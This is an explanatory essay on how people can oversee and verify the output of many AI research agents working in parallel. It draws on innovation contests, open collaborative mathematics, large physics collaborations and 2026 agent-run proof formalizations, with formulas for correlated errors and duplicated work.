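# Overseeing Many AI Research Agents at Once: Lessons from Contests, Open Mathematics and Big Science

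## What parallel AI research is and which human efforts it resembles

Parallel AI research means running many AI agents at once on one problem or field of study. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools, so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The agents may each attempt the whole problem separately, or work together and each take a part of it. Review is now the scarce resource for whoever oversees such an effort, because agents produce proofs, code and draft papers faster than anyone can read them, let alone decide which to trust.

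The efforts of 2026 vary widely in size. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI reports that about ten thousand of its agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. In a much smaller effort, two researchers at Purdue University paid 800 dollars a month for subscriptions and within weeks had more drafts and proofs than they could review in months (Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026).

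The imbalance goes well beyond these cases. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems for every stage of research up to June 2026 and found that output outpaced verification throughout. One of the systems wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Scientists who use AI only as an assistant have a milder form of the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

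People have run large parallel searches before, in innovation contests, open mathematical collaborations and big physics experiments. How much an overseer of AI agents can learn from these efforts depends on how closely the agents resemble the people who took part.

### How a group of agents works

A single agent works in cycles. The model reads its instructions and the record of what it has done so far, then writes a command to run code, open a paper or edit a file. The surrounding program executes the command and adds the output to the record, and the cycle repeats. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so anything the agent will need much later has to go into a separate file or database.

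Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the documentation for the company's coding agent, describes a common way to organize agents into a team. A person gives a task to a lead agent, which splits it into smaller tasks, puts them on a list and starts helpers. Each helper is a separate copy of a model with its own context window. Helpers claim tasks from the list, and a file lock prevents two of them from claiming the same one. They cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Helpers can also write to one another directly through mailboxes. The lead combines their findings.

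With a thousand agents, a database and a code repository replace the list. Martin's agents used them to claim tasks, leave notes and submit finished proofs. A shared record is a database, set of notes or repository through which agents see one another's work. It lets agents build on what others have found and limits duplication, in which two or more agents do the same work without adding to what is known. It can also lead to herding, in which agents follow others' choices instead of their own evidence, so their agreement is no longer informative.

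Some groups have no lead. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents agree on research directions in shared forums, where they discuss proposals and reject poor ones before running any experiments.

All three efforts above checked much of their mathematics with Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A Lean proof has to include even the trivial steps that a proof for human readers leaves out because an expert can fill them in. It also starts from the small part of mathematics already written in Lean, most of it in a community library named Mathlib. This can make a Lean proof far longer. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages, and the first complete Lean version, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes, runs to 13 million lines. Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow,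 but it does not check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so a person or another agent still has to do that.

### Three ways people have searched in parallel

In an innovation contest, a sponsor publishes a problem, many solvers work on it separately, and the best solution wins a reward. The sponsor needs only one excellent answer, so a wide range of approaches matters more than high average quality. Slides from Esbri (2023), a Swedish institute for research on entrepreneurship, present this reasoning, citing work by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, who wrote *Using the Crowd as an Innovation Partner* (2013). By this reasoning, contests suit problems that call for broad experimentation, where the sponsor does not know which mix of skills will succeed. *Changing the rules of the game* describes how Lakhani and co-workers invited algorithm specialists from outside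 biomedicine to write software for labelling genetic recombination in human T cells. Some entries ran over 1,000 times faster than existing methods.

A contest needs a problem that outsiders can understand and an easy way to score the answers. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* shows how much preparation that takes. The organisers wanted faster software for finding links between genes and traits. They restated the task as general mathematics, extracted a short reference program from about 98,000 lines of existing code, supplied test data, and asked for faster code whose output stayed within 0.1% of the original program's. Without such a score, judges can be overwhelmed. When a German prize for Fermat's Last Theorem opened in 1908, people sent in 621 incorrect proofs in the first year, according to Anthropic. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics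 research through open innovation competitions* describes three contests whose entries beat established algorithms, but it presents them as highlights, so they don't show how often contests fail.

In open collaborative mathematics, unlike in a contest, contributors publish partial results at once so that others can build on them. The best-known example is the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers began on his blog in 2009. Dozens of people worked in the comments on a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics (the density Hales–Jewett theorem), had the core of it within weeks, and published under a collective name. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project that aims to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean over several years, with an 86-page blueprint for the initial phase alone. According to the Esbri slides, such communities are governed by informal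 norms and suit problems where knowledge has to accumulate and contributions differ in kind. They need a problem that can be divided into parts, a record that newcomers can follow, partial results sound enough to build on, and people willing to share their ideas early. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Manage Outside Innovation* contrasts them with markets, in which outside innovators pursue their own interests and cooperate little.

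Big science is research in which hundreds or thousands of people share one instrument or dataset. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, each have around 3,000 scientific authors. Some members maintain the detector, others calibrate it or write the software, and small teams analyse the data. Before a paper leaves the collaboration, colleagues from outside the analysis team review it and the whole membership can comment. This arrangement suits questions that are too expensive for a small group to study and where a false announcement would be damaging. It needs money, patience and written rules, including rules on who counts as an author. A mistake in the shared calibration affects every result that uses it, which is one reason to have two experiments. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day, each using data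 from its own detector.

An effort with agents can combine features of all of these. The ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes belonged to groups that first worked separately, as in a contest, and later received one another's most useful findings, as in open mathematics.

### Where agents differ from human researchers

A contest sponsor can count on a thousand entrants having a thousand different educations. A thousand agents may be copies of one model. They will then tend to make correlated errors, that is, the same mistakes on the same problems, because they share training data and habits of reasoning. The effective number of a group expresses what this costs: it is the number of fully independent attempts or votes that the correlated group is worth. For *n* members whose errors have an average pairwise correlation *ρ*, a standard approximation is

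*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With no correlation the group is worth its full size, and with perfect correlation it is worth one member.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges, made from five small models with two prompt styles each, pick the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges of that kind could never bring the total to five, because *n*<sub>eff</sub> cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right far more often, 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

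Other panels show the same loss. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two votes on a simple right-or-wrong measure, and between 2.3 and 3.8 on a measure of how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion. These results come from models judging short answers. Agents that spend days on a proof, with different instructions and sources, may differ more from one another, so the figures are a reason for caution but should not be used to calculate how many independent researchers a group of agents equals. Human researchers also share textbooks and fashions, but a thousand agents can be copies of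 a single model, which is impossible with people.

Agents also have no career, no use for a prize and no reputation. A contest's prize attracts people whose skills the sponsor could not have named in advance, and the sponsor pays only the winners. Agents take part because an overseer starts them, and the overseer pays for their failed attempts too. The overseer also has to supply the variety that contest entrants would have brought, by choosing different models, instructions and reading matter. Reputation matters most in review, where a human referee who passes bad work risks damaging their own. Gusev and Bernal Neira answer that an overseer can measure an agent's record directly, and that this record is a firmer basis for trust than a reputation, which people rarely check. That seems right, but somebody has to measure the record, and measure it again whenever the model changes.

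Some differences favour the overseer. An overseer can copy an agent, restart it from the same point with one instruction changed, and compare what happens, which no one can do with a human colleague. A fresh copy can review the work with no memory of the reasoning that produced it. The program that runs an agent can log every command and message, which should make attribution (establishing which agent, person or step was responsible for a success or a failure) far easier than in a human collaboration. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day timeline and verbatim excerpts of the model's reasoning. But outsiders can see only what the log's owner releases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the 372 results on open mathematical problems that OpenAI published in October 2026 came with the prompts and a summary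 of the model's attempts.

The last difference is speed, which partly offsets the advantage of a full log. The agents on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, and a person reading one every ten seconds would need 7,500 hours to read them all. In a contest or a physics collaboration, the people who check the work read about as fast as the people who produce it, and the rules those efforts developed are built on that assumption.

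### Three levels of checking

Verification means checking whether a particular result is correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish three levels of verification: by machine, by other agents and by people.

Machine checking includes Lean proofs, reruns of a computation, automated tests and the scoring programs used in contests. It takes little effort, and its outcome does not depend on who produced the result. But a machine can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, and it cannot repeat a laboratory experiment on its own. Machine checking also works only on results that someone has put into a form a machine can check. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues.

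Review by other agents reaches further, because an agent can follow an informal argument, compare a formal statement with the claim in the paper, and search earlier literature for the same result. In the Purdue runs, every result had to pass review by an agent with no memory of the work, and agents caught every error the two researchers know of before either looked. No person reviewed the same material independently, so how much the agents missed is unknown. Gusev and Bernal Neira also had one developer's models check work from another's to make the review more independent. The measurements by Hossain and colleagues suggest that this helps less than hoped, because leading models from different companies shared errors about as much (a correlation of 0.42) as models from the same company (0.40).

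Human review adds understanding and makes a person accountable for the verdict, but it is slow and less reliable than its reputation suggests. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in a manuscript. Referees spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify it, and a proof assistant eventually settled the matter. People who cannot verify every result can still audit the effort by examining a sample of the results, or the record of how they were produced, and judging from that how reliable the whole is.

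## Choosing how many independent attempts to run

Running a hundred attempts at one problem can be worthwhile even when the overseer will use only the best one or two. As in innovation contests, a single outstanding attempt can settle the problem, and a poor one wastes only the resources used to run and reject it.

Economists have made this argument for decades. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, place it in a line of work going back to Richard Nelson's 1961 paper on parallel research and development. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, compare research with sales. A research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones, whereas a sales department would rather have 101 good salespeople because it earns the sum of what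 they all sell.

Some arithmetic shows what the extra attempts are worth. Suppose the quality of an attempt follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected quality of the best of *N* independent attempts is then

*μ* + *σ* × *m*<sub>*N*</sub>,

where *m*<sub>*N*</sub> is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The gains shrink quickly: the step from 10 to 100 attempts adds almost one standard deviation, and the next 900 attempts add only 0.73.

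The formula also shows why spread matters more than the average when many attempts are run. Suppose a conventional approach's results have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a riskier approach's have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For a single attempt, the conventional approach is better. With 100 attempts at each, the best conventional result should be about 2.51 and the best risky one about 3.26. This assumes the overseer can tell which attempt is best. When scores are noisy, the top-scoring attempt tends to be worse than its score suggests.

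### What extra entrants did in software contests

In a contest between people, adding entrants also gives each one less reason to try hard, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Some economists concluded that the ideal number of entrants was two. Terwiesch and Xu showed with a mathematical model that a sponsor can still gain from a larger field, because the greater variety of solutions sometimes outweighs the lost effort.

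Boudreau and colleagues measured both effects using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Each event divided several hundred entrants into rooms of at most 20 people, gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes, and scored the programs automatically. Entrants competed for rank within their own room. Nearly all rooms had 15 to 20 competitors, and the number varied partly because some people signed up but did not appear. This variation let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for competitors' skill. They counted each combination of one room and one problem as a contest, which gave them 9,661 contests across 645 problems.

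Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points, from a typical average of about 283. The room's top score fell by only 0.88 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. For the top score, the added chance of a high result roughly made up for the competitors' reduced effort.

The effect of adding competitors depended on the problem. TopCoder sorted its problems into 16 knowledge domains, such as geometry and graph theory. About half the problems involved only one domain and had a standard method of solution. On these, each additional competitor lowered the top score by 5.46 points. On problems that combined several domains, each additional competitor raised it by about 2.2 points. In one of these, competitors had to calculate the probability that a basketball team reaches a good scoring position, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened the problem solved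 it. A participant wrote afterwards that almost everybody had solved it differently.

Adding agents should not reduce each one's effort, as adding contestants does, because agents compete for neither prizes nor reputation. TopCoder's entrants lost just as much effort when no cash was on offer, presumably because their rank was still at stake. But doubling the number of agents without spending more halves the work each can do, and on a problem that takes days of work, this loss may outweigh the benefit of the extra attempts.

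The finding about uncertainty should apply to agents, at least in direction, so it makes sense to run many attempts when nobody knows which approach will work and only a few when a standard method exists. The effect sizes will not carry over, because they come from 75-minute tasks and small differences in the number of entrants.

### Solvers from distant fields

A larger field brings in outsiders, who sometimes have an advantage. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that firms had failed to solve in their own laboratories. InnoCentive posted the problems to a network of up to 80,000 scientists. On average, about 240 people read the full statement of each problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems. Solved problems had attracted an average of 17 submissions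 and unsolved ones seven, though this may be because easier problems attract more attempts.

Jeppesen and Lakhani asked 320 of the people who had submitted solutions to rate, from one to seven, how far the problem was from their own field. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The effect is modest and the statistical evidence for it is borderline, but the individual cases are striking. One firm could not explain a pathology it had seen in a research programme, even after consulting toxicologists and other specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her own field.

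These solvers chose their problems, presumably because they already saw a connection, and 72.5% of the winners built at least partly on existing solutions. Their success therefore doesn't show that any outsider would help. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that being an outsider becomes a disadvantage when the solver's field is very far from the problem's. Agents do not choose their problems, so telling one to think like a specialist in a random field, such as crystallography, reproduces the outside perspective but not the self-selection. An overseer could approximate the self-selection by giving each agent the literature of a different field, asking whether any method in it applies, and continuing only with the agents that find a plausible one.

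### How often people repeat one another

An extra attempt brings nothing new if it repeats an earlier one. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often this happens among people. They collected 1,368 ideas from five groups of students, who worked separately and typically contributed five ideas each. Two groups proposed products under $50 for college students, and the other three proposed new ventures, web-based products and classroom technologies.

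To avoid the roughly 200,000 comparisons needed to judge every pair of ideas within each group, Kornish and Ulrich gave raters lists of about 80 ideas. They asked the raters to put similar ideas together, then mark any that were essentially identical. Each pair appeared on about four lists and counted as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw it said so. By that standard, between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each group were distinct. Lowering the threshold to 50% changed the range to 69% to 87%.

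The rate of repetition also gives an estimate of how many ideas are left to find. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake: they mark each fish they catch and throw it back, and the sooner marked fish turn up again, the smaller the population must be. If a group can reach *T* different ideas, all equally likely, then *N* attempts should produce

*u* = *T* (1 − *e*<sup>−*N*/*T*</sup>)

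distinct ones. One of the student-product groups produced 290 ideas, of which 271 were distinct, so *T* is about 2,100. The estimates for the five groups ran from about 1,100 for classroom technologies to 2,700 for web-based products. The margins are wide, from 1,300 to 3,300 for the product group.

Few ideas were repeated because a few hundred draws cover only a small part of a pool of two thousand. The narrowest brief, classroom technologies, produced the most repeats. People would run out of new ideas too if enough of them tried. By the same formula, 10,000 ideas from the product group would contain only about 2,100 distinct ones.

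*T* also depends on who generates the ideas and how finely the raters distinguish them. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) applies the method to ideas from language models and notes that it estimates only how many ideas a particular technique can find. An overseer can therefore use it to compare two ways of setting up the agents. Repetition is not always a bad sign. Kornish and Ulrich found that ideas resembling many others received ratings as high as those of unusual ideas, or slightly higher.

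### How often language models repeat one another

Language models seem to run out of new ideas much sooner. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), only 200 of 4,000 model-generated research ideas on a topic were not duplicates. A pool of possible ideas as large as the students' would have yielded about 1,800 distinct ones. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and software, rather than people, judged which ideas were duplicates. The software converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted the idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8.

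That threshold probably exaggerates how often ideas repeat. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. When software compares an idea with thousands of earlier ones, at least one comparison is likely to exceed such a threshold. They were challenging *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argued that language models converge on a narrow range of answers. They did find that answers cluster. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

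*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest comparison with people, using the brief for student products under 50 dollars. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for students and 0.41 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Several later models came close to the students, but none matched them. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Each model's answers were still more alike than those of people given the same task.

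Terwiesch and colleagues found that a model's ideas varied much less when each came from a fresh session than when many came from a single session. A likely reason is that within a session the model can see its earlier ideas and avoid them. Copies of an agent started separately from the same instructions are in the same position as the fresh sessions, so keeping them separate prevents copying but doesn't ensure that their attempts differ.

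Ideas with similar content can still differ in quality, however. Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age consumers how likely they would be to buy each of 400 products, half proposed by students and half by GPT-4. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students' ideas, but their quality varied about as much and was higher on average.

### What correlation costs

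Suppose that something the attempts have in common, such as a blind spot of the model, gives their quality a correlation *r*. The shared part raises or lowers all the attempts together, so picking the best one gains nothing from it. Only the rest of the spread helps, and the expected best becomes

*μ* + *σ* × √(1 − *r*) × *m*<sub>*N*</sub>.

The table gives the gain over an average attempt, in standard deviations, and the effective number of attempts at *r* = 0.5.

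| Attempts | Gain, *r* = 0 | Gain, *r* = 0.2 | Gain, *r* = 0.5 | Effective number, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 | about 4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 | about 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 | about 55 |

When the correlation between attempts, *r*, is 0.9, a thousand attempts are about as useful as four independent ones. Correlation still reduces the value of extra attempts less than it reduces the value of extra votes. A hundred votes with a correlation of 0.5 are only as useful as two independent votes.

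For an overseer short of reviewers, the most useful comparison in the table is between adding agents and making them differ. With 100 attempts at *r* = 0.5, the expected gain is 1.77. Running 1,000 attempts would raise it to 2.29. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would raise it to 2.24 without producing 900 more results to check. The measurements of repetition cannot be used to estimate *r*, because they compare the content of short answers and *r* concerns the quality of finished attempts. They do suggest that an overseer should not assume *r* is zero.

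Many research tasks, such as proving a theorem, either succeed or fail. If every attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Now suppose there is an even chance that the model lacks some idea the proof needs, in which case every attempt fails, and that otherwise each attempt independently has a 2% chance. Each attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but 100 attempts have only a 43% chance of at least one success, and running more can never raise that above 50%.

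### What to vary before adding agents

Varying the starting material looks like the best first step. One of Terwiesch and colleagues' systems proposed new solutions to needs that students had identified, and this was particularly successful at increasing variety. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) provides similar evidence. A GPT-based system for generating artwork ideas reused concepts from its other runs 59% of the time when it chose from a supplied list and 74% when it could use any concept, though the two rates come from slightly different measures. For research agents, the equivalent would be to start each one from different papers, partial results or special cases.

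Different instructions also help if they change the task. Terwiesch and colleagues increased variety by assigning random personas, or constraints such as a product that must fold flat into an envelope. Inserting a Shakespeare sonnet into the prompt did much less. Azad and Baten also narrowed the gap between models and people by mixing personas. Rewording alone achieves little. In *Artificial Hivemind*, average similarity across 42 models was 0.82 for answers to one prompt and 0.78 across paraphrases of it. Forbidding one agent the standard technique and telling another to look for a counterexample is probably more useful than phrasing the same request in ten ways.

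Mixing models from different developers may add less variety than expected. Terwiesch and colleagues found that ideas pooled from four developers' models were about as varied as the students' ideas, but barely more varied than those from the best single model in the pool (0.763 against 0.756 on their measure). *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different providers' models gave similar solutions, leaning strongly towards digital technology, even when prompting made individual ideas more novel. This fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that models from different companies share many errors. Mixing is still an easy precaution against picking a model that repeats one kind of idea, as OpenAI's o3-mini did with desk organizers.

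Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, is the easiest way to vary the attempts but one of the weaker ones. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's variety score from 0.62 to 0.68, and output above 1 was often unusable.

An overseer can test any of these changes on a small batch before running a large one. Suppose 50 agents attempt a problem and a reader counts 40 distinct approaches. Kornish and Ulrich's formula then gives an estimate of about 108 approaches within reach, and another 50 agents should find about 25 new ones. If the reader counts only ten, the setup has almost no new approaches left to produce, and the overseer should change the starting material or the instructions before adding agents. A larger batch can be worthwhile after that. Terwiesch and colleagues found that coverage kept growing between 100 and 1,000 model-generated ideas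 and came close to that of people, although the models rarely reached some of the areas that the students had explored.

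## Dividing one large problem among many agents

Independent attempts make sense when a single agent could solve the whole problem. When the problem is too large for one agent, the overseer has to split it into parts, keep agents from doing the same part twice, and make sure the results fit together. Mathematicians have been working out how to do this with online volunteers since 2009.

### Volunteers and moderators

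Gowers's first Polymath project had no system for dividing the work, and participants commented wherever they had something to add. The argument ended up scattered across hundreds of comments, and turning it into a paper took longer than finding it, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*. Six professional mathematicians did most of the work. In *The polymath project* (2011), Cranshaw and Kittur analysed the comments and found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, although nearly everyone contributed something influential. They also found that leadership mattered to the project's success.

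Moderators had to read the contributions, judge them and fit the useful ones together. This is feasible with a few dozen contributors, but the whole project can move only as fast as the moderators can read.

Several later projects stalled. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on the eighth project, says that some began with as much activity as the first but met obstacles nobody could get past, and attention then fell too low to sustain them. The eighth project had an advantage because its problem came in stages. Its participants wanted to lower the bound in Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Each stage of the argument produced a number that the next stage used, so people could improve one stage without mastering the others, and any gain also improved the final bound.

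### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one, as addition does with whole numbers. The operation may satisfy laws, such as *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and set out to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether each magma that satisfies the first must also satisfy the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions, too many for any team of moderators to handle.

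Most of the answers follow from others. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. A single magma that satisfies some laws and breaks others can refute many implications at once. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations in Lean, together less than 3% of the total, and that programs derived the rest.

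The organisers let contributors look for techniques and use each one to settle as many questions as it could, instead of assigning everyone an equal share of the table. Equal shares would have worked badly because some questions were much harder than others. Automated methods settled millions, while about two dozen needed constructions of their own. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

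For work that did need an owner, the project automated a procedure that Tao had run by hand in an earlier collaboration. The organisers posted each task on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a contributor claimed it by commenting. A script allowed only one claimant at a time. The contributor then submitted a proof, which Lean and other programs checked and reviewers read before it entered the shared code. Anyone who got stuck could give a task back. More than fifty people worked this way, many of them strangers to one another, and they finished the main goal on 14 April 2025.

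Tao and the other organisers chose the problem because it suited this kind of division. They could list every question on the first day, a machine could check every answer, and an unanswered question did not delay work on the others. Few research problems have all three properties.

### The first Fermat run and its graph

A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rests on several deep theorems, each of which rests on others, so it does not come as a ready-made list of questions. Much of that material had never been written in Lean. Anthropic's first attempts to formalize the proof in 2026 started well, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, they duplicated work and lost track of which results depended on which. Anthropic reports that the failed attempts still supplied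 about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why an overseer can't simply write a large file with gaps and ask agents to fill them. Agents who edit the same files get in one another's way, and a change to one lemma forces Lean to recheck everything that depends on it.

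Prove2Me stores every statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent that cannot prove a theorem outright may submit a proof-sketch, which is a proof that assumes other statements, including unproved ones. Lean checks that the theorem follows from those statements. Each unproved statement becomes a task that any agent can take up or split again in the same way. This creates a graph that links every theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. When an agent proves the last of these, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

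Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. By Huang's theorem, if you choose more than half the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbours. The proof sketch derives this from three lemmas about matrices and one small linking result, so an agent could prove one of the lemmas without reading the main theorem.

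The arrangement has two weak points. An agent may build on a statement that turns out to be false, which happened in this example. A second agent disproved the statement, the first added a missing condition, and the corrected version worked. Agents may also write the same lemma in incompatible forms, so that neither version helps prove the other. To prevent this, the project leader publishes milestones, official versions of the main intermediate results, for agents to work from.

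The successful run lasted from August 7 to August 17, 2026, and Anthropic published the proof in September. Dozens of agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. Humans directed the work only through occasional remarks about priorities, such as finishing one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon.

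Anthropic's timeline also shows that the agents were poor at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took over a step that the team had expected to take weeks and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. A plan that fixed every agent's share on the first day would have been wrong within the week. Agents that take their next task from a current graph can adjust when estimates turn out to be wrong.

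The agents did not have to find the main divisions themselves, though, because the proof follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor. Kevin Buzzard, who compiled and checked the code, wrote on the Xena blog (*FLT*, 2026) that the proof faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it mathematically. The run is therefore strong evidence that agents can divide up a known argument, even a huge one, but little evidence that they can divide up a problem whose solution nobody has outlined.

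### A thousand agents and one lead

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me. Martin reports that the team had one lead and 999 helpers. They received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas from the first run. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask when a task was unclear.

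The agents' shared record was an ordinary SQL database, which can check that a task is free and assign it to an agent in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot both claim the same task. Hardware was a more basic obstacle. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so each of the thousand agents got its own virtual machine.

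The team finished about nine times faster than the first team, with at least ten times as many agents. It used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces), and its proof was a seventh as long. These gains can't be credited to the lead and the database alone, because the model was newer and the agents started with milestones and lemmas that the first team had to work out. But the run shows that general-purpose tools are enough to coordinate a thousand agents once somebody has identified the main parts of the problem.

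### Why a record of finished work is not enough

Agents can duplicate work even when each can read everything the others have done. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case from the logs of CORAL, a system in which agents pick their own experiments and share results and notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language.

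Two of the agents built the same two features within 13 minutes. They started from the same version of the code, and both decided to make it reject duplicate attribute names next. One submitted the change and raised the best score to 8.74. Two minutes later the other submitted nearly identical code, down to the name of a helper function, and also scored 8.74. This second agent had read the log only at the start of its session. Both agents noticed the overlap, but they then picked the same next feature. The second agent posted a note claiming it so that the others would stay away. The first had last checked the notes before that claim appeared, so it built the feature too. Both scored 9.79.

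A log of finished work doesn't show what agents are doing now, so they can still duplicate work in progress. The log can even make duplication more likely, because copies of one model that read the same log tend to draw the same conclusion about what to do next. Posting a claim on a task helps only if the other agents read it before choosing their own tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their system without assignments. Normally, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all results and gives each worker a different experiment. In one test, the Advisor proposed three different tasks, but the program withheld them from the workers. All three workers built the same text-decoding feature, and none improved the score. The same overlap occurred in both repeat runs. Across four comparisons, withholding assignments cut average progress by 10% to 84%. The Advisor accounted for at most 2.3%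 of the cost of running the models.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar convergence. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When each agent in a group had to "create something impressive", more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could talk to one another.

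### How many collisions to expect

Kornish and Ulrich's formula for distinct ideas also applies to tasks. If *M* agents each pick one of *T* open tasks at random, without knowing what the others pick, the exact version of the formula gives the expected number of tasks that at least one agent works on:

*T* × (1 − (1 − 1/*T*)<sup>*M*</sup>).

Every agent beyond that number repeats another's work. The table compares random choice with a system of claims that allows one agent per task.

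| Agents | Open tasks | Tasks covered at random | Agents wasted at random | Agents left over with claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 43 | 57 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 17 | 3 | 0 |

When 400 tasks are open, about 11 of 100 agents duplicate another agent's work, which an overseer might tolerate. When 50 tasks are left, about 57 agents duplicate work, and seven tasks have nobody working on them. Having agents claim tasks would cover those seven, but 50 agents would have nothing to do under any system, so the overseer also has to reduce the team.

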